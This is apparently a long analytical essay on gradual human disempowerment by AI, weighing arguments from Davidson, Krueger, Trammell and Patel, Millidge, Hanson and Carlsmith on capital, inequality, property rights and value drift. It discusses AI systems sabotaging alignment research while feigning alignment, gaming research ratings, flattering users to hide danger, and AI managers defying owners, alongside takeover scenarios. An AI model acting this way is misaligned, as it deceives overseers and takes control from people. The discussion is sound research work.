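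Krueger considers the objection that gradual disempowerment relies on misalignment very weak, because he thinks today's systems are not aligned and the process is already under way. He has a point. A broader definition of "misalignment" makes it easier to show that gradual disempowerment depends on it, but makes the term less useful for working out how to prevent it. If the term covers every failure to serve people's considered interests, it includes the ministry's obedient system, which no amount of work on obedience would fix. The ministry's system counts as aligned if misalignment means only disobedience, yet it still does harm, so misalignment in that sense doesn't fully account for gradual disempowerment.

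### Would flawed AI stay flawed?

Davidson thinks the most distinctive case is one where AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, but he doubts that they would stay that way for long. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to take years, and in that time people could set millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. If each system did the work of one researcher at that speed, a million of them would do 100 million researcher-years of work in a year.

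Davidson expects one of two results. If the systems are aligned well enough to make real progress, they will produce better-aligned successors, which will do better alignment research in turn, and the remaining flaws will disappear. If they make little progress, one possible reason is that they are deliberately sabotaging the work while pretending to be aligned, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI.

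A less sinister possibility is that the systems are pursuing the wrong target, such as high ratings for their research, whether or not it solves the problem. Such systems would not try to stop people from improving their checks on the research, and once rewarded, they would have no reason to hide what they had done. Davidson thinks people would probably notice the flaws. Their attempts to fix them might succeed, or might accidentally produce systems that do seek power. But he admits that the flaws might persist, or that people might learn how to build truthful AI that serves human interests and choose not to.

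The argument works only if a large amount of fast labour can finish alignment research. Christiano's account of proxies gives a reason to doubt this, because people can't easily measure whether alignment research is right and might reward millions of systems for work that only looks convincing. Davidson raises further doubts himself. The difficulty might grow with the systems' intelligence and the complexity of what they do, so that each generation poses a harder problem than the last. Working out what people would want on reflection could also be hard, and a society losing interest in the question might devote less and less effort to it. The argument therefore shows that the middle condition needs an explanation, but not that it is unstable.

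### Successionism

People might also stop wanting to keep control. Successionism is the view that it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Matthew Barnett, for example, argued in a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. He observed that aristocrats lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that people don't generally regard that as bad. Davidson also thinks successionism is good if the AI is well aligned.

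A commenter made a similar suggestion, that people could widen their moral circle to include AI systems. Duvenaud asked in reply whether he could have all of the commenter's possessions, arguing that this might not seem so undesirable either if the commenter learned to care enough about him. He agreed that a takeover is by definition desirable to anyone who comes to value whoever ends up in control, but asked why such a person shouldn't learn to be happy with anything at all. He was also unsure that the new rulers would extend their moral circle to humans.

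Some successionists want to hand control to AI deliberately, either because they prefer that outcome or because they think AI will take control anyway and a planned transfer would go better. Mowshowitz has yet to see such a proposal with much chance of avoiding human extinction. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud describes how successionism could threaten people who had only asked to be left alone. In his example, a family lives comfortably on an acre of land, and others begin to see this as "criminally decadent" because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic or morally superior.

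Successionism makes AI takeover harder to distinguish from the slower process. A takeover happens against the will of the people displaced, so a handover that everyone wanted would not count, even if the AI systems sought power. Krueger worries that people might deliberately build power-seeking AI and give it control, even when they know how to build AI that doesn't seek power. That would be a takeover for those who objected, but a change in human values would have caused it, and technical methods of preventing power-seeking would not stop people who wanted power-seeking AI.

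### Davidson's best case for the risk

After criticising the paper, Davidson tries to make the strongest case for it. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. In this scenario, developers can prevent AI systems from seeking power, but the most competitive systems still spend some of the resources they handle on worthless aims of their own. Using these systems gives people an advantage over other people, even though it weakens humanity as a whole relative to AI.

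People like to believe that their behaviour makes sense, so views that excuse it become popular. Some might say that if an AI wants to make paperclips, that may be a good use of resources, while others claim not to care what happens 20 years from now. Successionism lets people see humanity's replacement by AI as a good outcome. AI companies sell flattering assistants that play down the danger, because customers prefer them, and cut back on research that would make their products look bad. Governments favour narratives that justify racing ahead. Rivalry thus creates demand for comforting beliefs, the assistants supply them, and people who hold them hand over still more control to AI.

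Some people see what is happening and invest to keep their share of the future. But they remain a shrinking minority because they disapprove of the AI business and so tend to start fewer companies, and those who do take part often adopt the beliefs that justify it.

Davidson also considers why leaders wouldn't stop this. There might be hundreds of them, and some have a history of hostility that leads them to reject mutually beneficial deals. Their own lives aren't in danger, so they have little selfish reason to act. Treaties are also hard to verify. Before one country could trust another's promises, its AI would have to inspect all of the other's code and training data. The other country refuses because it hasn't been able to verify the inspecting AI, which might pass on its secrets. Eventually, people who want to compete have to use superintelligent systems that divert more than 99% of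 the resources to the systems' own ends and give their users only a tiny benefit.

Davidson mentions a bargain that shows how individual choices could add up. A group accepts a 1% higher chance of catastrophe after 20 years in return for a 5% rise in its relative status before then. If 20 groups all accept, their gains in status roughly cancel out. If the added risks are independent, the combined chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Davidson suspects that most people would refuse the bargain because they would expect long and very comfortable lives and not want to risk them.

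He finds the overall scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still thinks changes on this scale are unlikely. He expects fewer people to hold power than the scenario assumes, which would make agreement easier. Because the AI systems in the scenario are misaligned, it is at most a new route to harm from misaligned AI.

Davidson therefore also considers a version of the scenario in which developers have solved alignment. In it, companies could make truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and honest systems would embarrass them. Staff don't want to admit this to themselves, so even the owners end up without a truthful adviser. A few truth-seekers might keep their share of global wealth, but that share could be below 1%, and they would lose any vote on how to use the rest of the universe.

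This version is also coherent, and it comes closest to a risk that is separate from misalignment. Its weakest assumption is that nobody with power consults a truthful system, even in private. Davidson notes that AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest answers for themselves, and a company could use a truthful model internally without selling it.

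Davidson also doubts that culture would shift very far, because radical change often comes when an older generation dies, and he doesn't expect that to happen here. One critic replied that old people mostly lose their influence long before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the people who produce culture, and that the paper predicts the same loss of influence for almost all humans.

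## Would control pass to no one, or to a few people?

If AI systems do all the work and obey their owners, the money that used to pay wages goes to those owners. Davidson bases his second reduction on this point, arguing that without misalignment, gradual disempowerment would be another way of concentrating power, with a small group of people rich and powerful and everyone else left with little influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

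### Where the wages go

Owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and everything else productive apart from labour, have historically received between 20% and 40% of income in developed countries. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why this share has stayed in that range. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. If robots could swing the hammers, extra hammers would stay useful, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%. This would happen only if machines could replace people in all important work. If some important services still needed people, spending would shift towards those services, and labour's share could even rise.

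Some of this income would not reach human owners if AI systems could keep what they earned. Davidson expects them to earn nothing by default, because the software and the chips both have owners. Even if AI systems drew wages, competition would push the wages down. If a system pays $1 an hour to rent its computer and sells an hour's work for $1.50, the spare 50 cents makes it worthwhile to start more copies until an hour's work sells for little more than $1. The systems then have almost nothing to save, and nearly all the money goes to the owner of the computers. Bostrom expected the incomes of uploaded minds to fall in the same way. If AI wages stayed high anyway, Davidson thinks governments could easily tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

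One of Davidson's critics objected that the same reasoning would prove that companies never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs. Yet some companies earn more than they spend and use the profit to build lasting advantages of scale. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall completely to running costs, though he expected them to come close. The critic has a point, because even if the average wage were low, a few AI systems could earn more and save the extra. Over time those few would hold most AI-owned wealth, provided the law let them keep their savings.

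### How unequal would the owners be?

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth. But poorer households hold much of their wealth in houses, which add nothing to an automated economy. The richest 1% own 54% of the public company shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest a Gini coefficient for income of about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

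Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone will earn the same return, and shares of wealth will stay as they are. Trammell and Patel think the wealth gap would widen, because the rich tend to save more and some investments are open only to them. They expect most of the world eventually to belong to people who were rich at the start, saved nearly everything and restricted what their heirs could do with the money. Newcomers sometimes overtake old fortunes today by founding companies, but this would stop once the founders were AI systems owned by the people who held those fortunes.

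Access to the fastest-growing companies is already unequal. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by 2025, according to Trammell and Patel. They add that new firms often grow fastest while still private, when only founders, early employees and private investors share in the gains. A commenter on Davidson's notes said that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Another commenter replied that such rules shut out AI systems at least as firmly as people. Closed markets are therefore a reason to expect that the owners will be a small group of people rather than AI systems.

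Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) considers how such a class would treat everyone else. It argues that powerful people and organisations lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI supplies their income, much as they do in a rentier state when oil supplies it. It also argues that money would buy far more than it does now. Today a rich investor may fail to recognise a brilliant engineer, or the engineer may refuse to work for the investor. Anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of an AI engineer that would not refuse. Energy companies and landlords would prosper by trading with AI firms and with one another, while a chain of cafes would fail because its customers had no income.

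Much would depend on the rulers, as a comparison of two oil states shows. Drago and Laine quote it from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had governed each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how rulers judge the threats to their hold on power. If they are right, even an outcome like Oman's is uncertain under automation, because a ruler with automated police has less to fear from neglected subjects.

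Davidson thinks the owners could keep all living people comfortable with a small part of a large fortune, provided that the population didn't grow too fast. A commenter worried that an owner might prefer to use the resources for something else, such as simulations of humanity's finest moments. Concentration of power could therefore still end in an existential catastrophe, but some person would have chosen it, unlike a catastrophe that followed the loss of all human control.

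Drago and Laine's scenarios go beyond inequality among humans, ranging from a richer and more static Norway, through a permanent aristocracy, to extinction through a slow shift of resources towards AI. They expect humans to control the powerful organisations "at least for a while". An earlier version of their chapter on capital, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, clarifies that its main concern is humanity's collective position. The intelligence curse explains well why the owners might abandon everyone else, but not how the owners themselves would lose control.

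### The landowners who missed the factories

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) bases such an explanation on what happened to landed aristocrats. Before the industrial revolution, they owned most of the capital and controlled politics in almost every society. Canals, railways and factories needed huge investments, so the aristocrats seemed ideally placed to own the new economy too. But within one or two centuries they were at best a minor force, even in many countries that had no violent revolution.

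A landlord who sold his fields to buy a share of everything new, as an index fund today buys a share of every large listed company, would have found little to buy. Most of the growth came from firms that didn't exist yet, and many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landlords were also bad at pricing their land for industrial use. They could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus because they knew what a field would yield, but only the industrialist knew what a factory there would earn.

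Millidge infers that some of the value of a fast-growing economy will always go to newcomers, so the original owners' share will keep shrinking. If newcomers take 1% in every round of growth, the original owners keep 0.99ⁿ after n rounds, or about half after 69. If newcomers take 50%, which Millidge considers closer to the historical rate, the original owners have less than 1% after seven rounds. In an AI economy, the newcomers would be AI agents with their own money. People might be far richer than today, but their share of the economy would shrink towards zero.

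LessWrong readers disputed the history in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families that survived with their titles. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million people, or about 2%. One commenter guessed that only a tiny fraction of the old nobility still lives on rents. Another asked how many aristocrats went bankrupt, became industrialists or stayed rich. Figures like these are necessary because either side could cite two or three famous families as examples.

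Even if the typical landlord lost everything, he lost it to other people. A self-made mill owner in Lancashire worked for himself and could keep his profits, whereas an AI system that founded a company would normally work for its owner. One commenter imagined an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats held some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of workers and industrialists were devoted to enriching them. These aristocrats would probably have kept their share. The commenter assumed an alignment method that doesn't put its users at a competitive disadvantage. If the AI were unreliable, owners would face the landlords' problem again, since managers who knew more than the owners could keep part of the profits.

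Millidge admits there is little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy. Davidson similarly sees no reason why competition should favour AI systems that own themselves. An investor who wants to keep up can let an AI make as much money as possible, with no oversight, and still own what it earns.

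### A firm without an owner

Firms that AI systems run for themselves could come to own most capital by reinvesting more of their returns than people do. Suppose people own 95% of all capital, these firms own 5%, and both earn a return of 10% a year. People consume 4 percentage points and reinvest the other 6, while the firms reinvest all 10. The ratio of human to AI wealth starts at 95 to 5, or 19, and with continuous compounding it shrinks by a factor of e^(0.04t) over t years. Human and AI wealth are equal when that factor reaches 19, which takes ln 19 ÷ 0.04, or about 74 years. After another 74 years, people own 5% and the firms own 95%.

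People would have little reason to object along the way, because they would be getting richer. When the firms' holdings equal theirs, human wealth and consumption are both about 83 times what they were at the start. People lose influence only because their share of total wealth shrinks. This happens sooner in a faster-growing economy if people keep spending the same fraction of their income. If returns are 30% and people still consume 40% of their income, the firms' wealth grows 12 percentage points a year faster than people's, and the firms draw level in about 25 years.

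Suppose that each of these firms has human shareholders. The firms behave as before, and the 5% still grows into half and then 95%, but people own all of it. The calculation now compares two groups of people, savers and spenders, and the savers overtake the spenders after 74 years. Trammell and Patel forecast this kind of shift in wealth towards savers. The same growth rates lead to either human disempowerment or extreme inequality among people, depending on whether anyone owns the firms.

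A firm could come to have no human owner if the law allowed it, and some people want this. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) interviews Assadi, who wrote the blog post "The Case for AI Property Rights" and is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI labs. Humans could also lose control less obviously, through charities and trusts. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts that commit to spending slowly. A charitable foundation has no shareholders, and if AI systems replaced its human trustees, it would save like the firms in the example, for a purpose that nobody alive could change.

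Human shareholders might also own a firm in name only. Millidge notes that investors already have limited control over companies, because managers know and care more about any one company than investors do. If AI managers reinvested every dollar and the shareholders could never make them pay a dividend or change course, the firm would behave like one without an owner. But such managers would be defying the people they work for, which is a failure of intent alignment. The example avoids misalignment only if the firm lacks an owner because of the law or a purpose fixed by people now dead.

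Taxation could stop the process in either version. A 40% tax on the firms' profits would cut their growth from 10% to 6%, and people would keep their 95% share even if they spent all the revenue. Davidson's tax of more than 50% would be higher than necessary, at least while governments could collect it.

### Would property rights hold?

Shares, taxes and trusts all depend on a state that enforces the rules, and some responses to Trammell and Patel's essay doubted that any state would. *Dos Capital*, a roundup of those responses, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka adds that property rights have not been robust against changes of this size in the past. The two objections involve different dangers. If a superintelligence ignored its owners' claims, that would be an AI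 takeover. In the historical cases, such as land reform, conquest and communist revolution, control of property passed from one group of people to another. A ruler with a robot army might take shareholders' property in the same way, which would again concentrate power.

Owners can also escape the state without overthrowing it. Trammell and Patel think that automation will make capital harder to tax, because robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce and so can go anywhere. If an investor has equal capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment into the other. At a return of 5%, it takes most of a decade to hold twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax. At a return of 100%, it takes less than a year. A country that attracted capital this way might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and other countries could no longer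 pressure it to raise its taxes. Davidson's confidence that governments could easily tax AI income therefore assumes more international cooperation than exists today.

Trammell and Patel also see grounds for hope. While democracy lasts, a government could redistribute income more freely than now, because it would no longer need to preserve people's incentive to work hard. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the ways of doing so by how much control they give people. A basic income leaves citizens with only their votes. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state act as a shareholder on their behalf, and "universal basic capital" makes citizens shareholders themselves. At the extreme, each citizen would hold a switch that could shut down some valuable piece of equipment, so people could withdraw their machines as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho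 acknowledge that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but it would give people power over the economy that didn't depend on a court.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are no longer useful for production may still have leverage because they can cause destruction. A society could perhaps find a safe way to turn this into a say in how laws are written, much as the gym replaced the exercise people used to get from work. A co-author of Kulveit and colleagues' paper replied that such violence mostly endangers other people and does little harm to a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, rulers would want a smaller and more closely guarded population. This reply seems right, because citizens who can hurt one another but not the government give it a reason to watch them but no reason to treat them generously.

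### Could the last rulers lose control too?

If the reduction is right so far, and a few dozen owners and officials end up with everything, they would also have to lose power before humans lost all control. Kulveit compares this to monarchies in which kings kept their titles after other people had taken over the decisions. The commenter who objected to this comparison thought that force, or the threat of it, was a major reason kings lost power.

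Another commenter added that the title and the power had never matched very well. Medieval kings claimed complete authority but governed by agreement with wealthy nobles, who could remove them. The nobles put up with a king because his court settled their disputes with relatively little bloodshed. As kings gained the power they had always claimed, the nobles lost this reason to have one. A president or chief executive who mainly settled disputes between AI-run departments might be in a similar position. If the departments learnt to settle disputes among themselves, the organisation would not need the person at the top for its daily running.

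The monarchy shows that rulers can become ceremonial, but it doesn't show that power can pass to no one, because the kings' authority went to parliaments, ministers and voters, who were all human. In an automated state, the rulers' authority could go to rival officials, which would be a human power struggle. It could also go to AI systems that stopped taking orders, which would be a takeover if the systems had sought that control. For all humans to lose power peacefully, the rulers would have to give theirs away.

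Krueger thinks powerful people might knowingly hand control to AI. In his example, someone accepts a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over their domain and does as it pleases. Each such bargain puts pressure on other people. Suppose ten owners each hold a tenth of the world's wealth, and one accepts the bargain because it adds 5 percentage points to the annual growth of their wealth. After 50 years, that owner has about 58% of the total and each of the others has less than 5%. An owner who cares about the distant future may have to accept the same terms to have any influence left by then. If all ten accept, their AIs will own everything after a century, even though nobody was deceived.

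Davidson replied that this story involves misalignment, since an owner with aligned AI could leave the estate to a system that kept representing their interests. Krueger denied this, saying his point was that circumstances can force people to trade long-term aims against short-term ones. But his example works only if the faster-growing system will not represent its owner later, because nobody would have to accept the bargain if a faithful system grew just as fast. His case therefore depends on the continuing alignment tax he expects, and it looks weak if that tax turns out to be small. The bargain is also less tempting to people who expect to be alive when the hundred years are up.

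The ten owners would all do better by agreeing not to use such systems, but they could have trouble dividing the gains, as Krueger pointed out. Suppose two rulers would gain 100 units between them from ending a race. Any division leaves both better off than continuing, so neither has an obvious reason to accept less than the other. If each is equally likely to insist on 50 or 60, their demands total no more than 100 only a quarter of the time. With ten rulers who each insist on 10 or 12, the chance is about one in a thousand. Real negotiators can lower their demands, but each has a reason to wait for someone else to go first, and the race continues while they wait.

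Davidson expects a small elite to manage this, because its members will deal with one another repeatedly and can get honest advice from AI. Repeated dealings help enforce a bargain, since anyone who cheats can expect to suffer for it later. They help much less with choosing a bargain, because many different divisions would be stable once everyone had accepted them. Agreement is still more likely among a small number of rulers, as the example shows, so the concentration of power that harms everyone else makes it easier for them to keep control. If they fail to agree and their AI systems are obedient, the likely result is a war or a single winner. They would all lose control only if the race also pushed them into using AI systems that keep some of their winnings for themselves.

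## When is a change in values a loss?

The values that guide society will probably change whoever ends up in control. People in 1600 had no say in the values of 1800, and people in 1800 had no say in today's, yet few people now would want to return to the values of 1600 or 1800. If values have always changed without anyone's consent, drift through AI may be no worse than the drift human generations would have produced anyway.

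The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questions whether humanity has any control over its future to lose. Over the past ten thousand years, nobody decided that large states would arise, slavery would become common or social hierarchies would harden. Nobody chose the modern world or really understood it as it arrived. Garfinkel argues that no generation gets to choose the future while competition is strong or values drift at random, although a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

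He suggests three clearer worries. Even the most powerful people could have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. Future people could be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity could miss a rare chance to take control of its future for the first time, by coordinating well and making some things permanent. *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people inside a simulation, illustrates the first worry. Its characters may have almost as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers did, but far less over their own lives.

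All three could come true even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. Garfinkel compares the missed chance to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed because of politics, not the bomb's design. He adds that missing the chance would be bad only if the people who took it would have chosen something better than the default.

Matthew Barnett, who compared human disempowerment to the decline of the aristocracy, expects AI systems with different values to behave much like other newcomers. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, he predicts that they will campaign for legal rights, take jobs and buy property, and that trading with them may well leave people better off. But people can grow richer while their share of the future shrinks, so he could be right without answering the worry about the long run.

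Garfinkel thinks the AI revolution could turn out much worse by present values than the farming revolution did by the values of hunter-gatherers. But he distinguishes a worse outcome from less freedom to choose the outcome. The history of unchosen change is a good reason to doubt that AI would take away control that people once had, but it is little evidence of how bad the result would be.

### Unaligned descendants

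The economist Robin Hanson takes the objection further in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), arguing that the default future was never going to be aligned with present values, even without AI. He assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants would soon have very different values. The change might come so fast that they would live alongside us, in conflict with us and more powerful than we are.

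Hanson sees three main differences between this future and the one in which a single AI rapidly improves itself and takes over. The descendants are made of flesh instead of metal, which he doubts can matter much. The change is slower. And a world of competing descendants is more likely than a lone AI to respect the property of obsolete people, so older minds might retire on their investments. He admits that even this respect is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace. One reader objected that he had left out another difference, that everyone dies in the takeover story. Hanson replied by asking how sure anyone can be that fast-changing human descendants wouldn't kill their elders.

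In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, Hanson attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which ignorance makes worse. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had foreseen them, and that progress happened partly because they didn't.

Much of the argument depends on the third assumption, which is hard to defend without AI. Hanson's own essay *Our Big Oops* projects that on current trends the world's population and economy will soon peak and decline, and innovation will stop. If culture changes at the pace of the economy, a stagnating human world would drift slowly. The fiftyfold acceleration would then have to come from AI or some comparable technology, such as uploaded minds, and AI would have caused most of the fast drift.

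### One case, three standards

Whether such drift is a loss depends on what it is measured against. Imagine a civilisation in 2400 that produces a million times as much as ours. Nearly all its members are AI systems, which trade, build and do research. Ten million humans live among them in comfort, about one for every 800 people alive today. The AI systems are highly intelligent, but hardly any are conscious, so there is little experience in this world apart from that of the humans. It came about because human birth rates fell and AI systems multiplied, without any AI system seizing power or anyone being killed.

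One standard is what people want now. Most people alive today would probably be dismayed by this future, so it is a loss by their preferences. For many of them, it would probably still be a loss if the machines were conscious and happy, because people care about their own families and their own kind. But this standard would also have counted many improvements as losses. A free citizen of ancient Athens who approved of slavery would have seen its abolition as decline.

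The preferences of the people who live in the future can't settle whether a change in values is a loss. The ten million humans may be perfectly content, but drift shaped what they want. Carlsmith points out in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that nearly everyone is glad that history didn't produce people with different values in their place. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad of this too.

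A second standard is what people would endorse if they knew more and had thought longer. Carlsmith's example is Aristotle, who defended slavery. If someone could have explained to Aristotle's satisfaction why slavery is wrong, then he would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had prevented its abolition. Abolition can therefore count as a gain for the Greeks even though they didn't want it.

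Under this standard, the civilisation of 2400 is a loss if people who reflected carefully would still care a great deal about conscious experience. Most people probably would, but that is a prediction about psychology, and they could disagree. Yudkowsky gives consciousness as an example of something whose absence would leave the future without value. Carlsmith knows people who see a much weaker link between consciousness and moral importance. They are sympathetic to illusionism, the view that consciousness as we usually conceive of it is an illusion.

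The third standard is value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. If experience is the only thing good in itself, the civilisation is a huge waste, with ten million good lives where there might have been trillions, even if everyone who reflected on it approved. If instead knowledge and achievement are good whether or not anyone experiences them, the same civilisation might be far better than ours. People who believe in this kind of value have no agreed way to find out which view is true.

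This standard also doesn't necessarily give humans a special place. A commenter on another of Carlsmith's essays wrote that the disappearance of the Neanderthals is little evidence that the world took a bad path, and that what matters is whether there are still beings who want to increase welfare and can. If the machines of 2400 were conscious and flourishing, someone who thinks that only welfare matters would probably call their civilisation a triumph.

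Reflection seems the most useful of the three standards for deciding what counts as drift worth preventing. It allows for moral progress, which present preferences do not, and people can begin to apply it without first settling whether there are moral facts. Its weakness is that people might reach different conclusions by reflecting.

### Hanson's fourth standard

Hanson also worries about value drift, but he means something else by it. His essay on the "big oops" treats culture as a product of natural selection. Selection works only if there are many varied cultures, if bad ones fail, and if neither the environment nor the cultures change too fast. He compares the process to a fast car with slow steering, which will sooner or later run off a bumpy, winding road.

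Hanson thinks conditions for cultural evolution were good three hundred years ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease killed off the ones that went wrong. Since then, he argues, most of them have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one worldwide elite culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, the economy doubles in less than 20 years, and activists push for changes that have little to do with survival. Business practices still improve because a single firm can try something new, but it is harder for anyone to change shared norms alone. Hanson thinks these norms have been drifting for a century or more, with falling fertility as his clearest example.

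The standard here is adaptiveness, or how well a culture helps its members and their descendants survive and multiply. Hanson's remedies for cultural drift in *The End of Culture* include getting people to value adaptation more and letting capitalism run nearly everything, even government and fertility. He suggests that drift "might be fixed soon after AIs replace humans wholesale in the economy", because capitalism already runs most of the AI world.

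By this standard, the civilisation of 2400 has solved the problem, since its members are thriving and multiplying. But it is also close to the world of mindless economic structures that Bostrom described as a disaster. Hanson defends adaptiveness because a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything else. That is a good reason to want some adaptiveness, but it doesn't make adaptiveness valuable for its own sake, and a lineage that gave up everything else to survive would have nothing left to achieve.

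### Why drift through AI could go further

Garfinkel's main reason to treat AI as a special case is that human biology biases people strongly towards certain values, even if it doesn't strictly limit them, and AI systems need not share these biases. Across very different cultures, people have mostly loved their children, enjoyed company and disliked pain. One reader suggested in reply that, on some absolute scale, human values 150,000 years ago were not so different from ours. If so, the tolerable results of past drift are weak evidence about AI, because that drift took place within bounds that AI systems lack.

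Hanson expects AI values to stay fairly human because companies will build AI systems to fill roles that people used to fill, and laws and social pressure will constrain those systems as they constrain people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, since a system can fit into the human economy without having anything like human values, and the law may not restrain AI systems that hold most of the hard power. Today's language models learn from human writing, which supports Hanson's view at the start. But roles push AI systems to be human-like only while they involve dealing with humans. That pressure would fade in an economy like Critch's production web, where automated firms deal mainly with one another.

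Values may also drive change less than the word "drift" suggests. Garfinkel notes that people did not take up farming because they had become less egalitarian or fonder of slavery. Technology and economics changed first, and values largely followed. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. Another commenter countered that for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in southern China, despite similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agrees that such cultural differences can be important and long-lasting, but thinks technology matters more over very long periods. If he is right, a technology that lets societies run without people could be expected to change those societies' values more than any earlier technology did.

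How the new values spread also matters. Hanson observes that the Amish and the Haredim, two strictly religious groups with large families, have been doubling about every 20 years. At that rate, a group of 400,000 people would double 15 times in 300 years and number about 13 billion. Its values would dominate the world without anyone outside the group changing their mind. A type of AI system that doubled every month would grow by the same factor in 15 months.

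Growth of this kind is evidence that a value helps its holders multiply, but not about whether people would endorse it on reflection. Good arguments at least sometimes track what people would endorse. In practice, change through argument is hard to separate from other kinds of change, since arguments, economic interests and wars all helped end slavery. AI systems could also change minds without giving good reasons. The distinction is therefore useful only if "change through argument" means change that people would still accept after learning what persuaded them and who wanted them persuaded.

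Hanson denies that reason did much to change values in the past. Carlsmith takes him to hold that the ancient Greeks would be horrified by modern values even on reflection, and also that we should copy the Greeks by leaving the future alone. Anyone who accepts both claims should expect a future that would horrify them too. If the values of human descendants will drift that far, the natural conclusion is that people should worry more about human drift rather than less about AI.

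Carlsmith is uncomfortable with that conclusion. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral rules. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, since she never existed. But choosing which people will exist based on their values is an alarming kind of power, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson is right to be uneasy about it.

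### Would other people's values do any better?

The case against AI values often rests on the claim that value is fragile. Yudkowsky argues that a future that didn't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth, and that even a slightly wrong definition of happiness could lead to a worthless future. The same reasoning applies to proxies, which can fail once a powerful system optimises hard for them.

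Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) asks why the worry about AI values diverging from ours wouldn't also apply between humans. Most moral traditions agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But taken to extremes, one recommends filling the universe with the most intense pleasure possible, and another with songs of praise to God. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on much with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Given unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would seek a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one. Yudkowsky lists living in a machine that simulates perfect experiences among the changes that would destroy all value, but some of Carlsmith's friends would happily spend their lives in one.

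Carlsmith says nobody has properly defended the convenient hypothesis that humans would converge on the same values if they reflected for long enough. AI researchers often describe a trained network as a tangle of conflicting impulses that could settle in many different ways as it reflects, and the same is true of people. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after a book slightly changes them.

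Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks that many people with such power would create something far better than paperclips. His essay is more useful for showing that much of what looks like a problem about AI values is a problem about the balance of power. People with conflicting values live together tolerably because none of them can remake the world alone. Spreading power among many AI systems is not enough to solve the problem, since a world shared by machines that want staples and machines that want drawing pins might contain nothing that people value. Those with good values don't need to rule, but they need enough power to protect those values.

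A commenter objected that if every new being with different values made the rest of us worse off, ordinary population growth would also be bad for us, since each birth dilutes everyone else's power. Yet few people would be better off on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants than on one with 8 billion. The commenter doubts that it would be worse to share the world with 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AI systems, provided they weren't warlike or united against humans.

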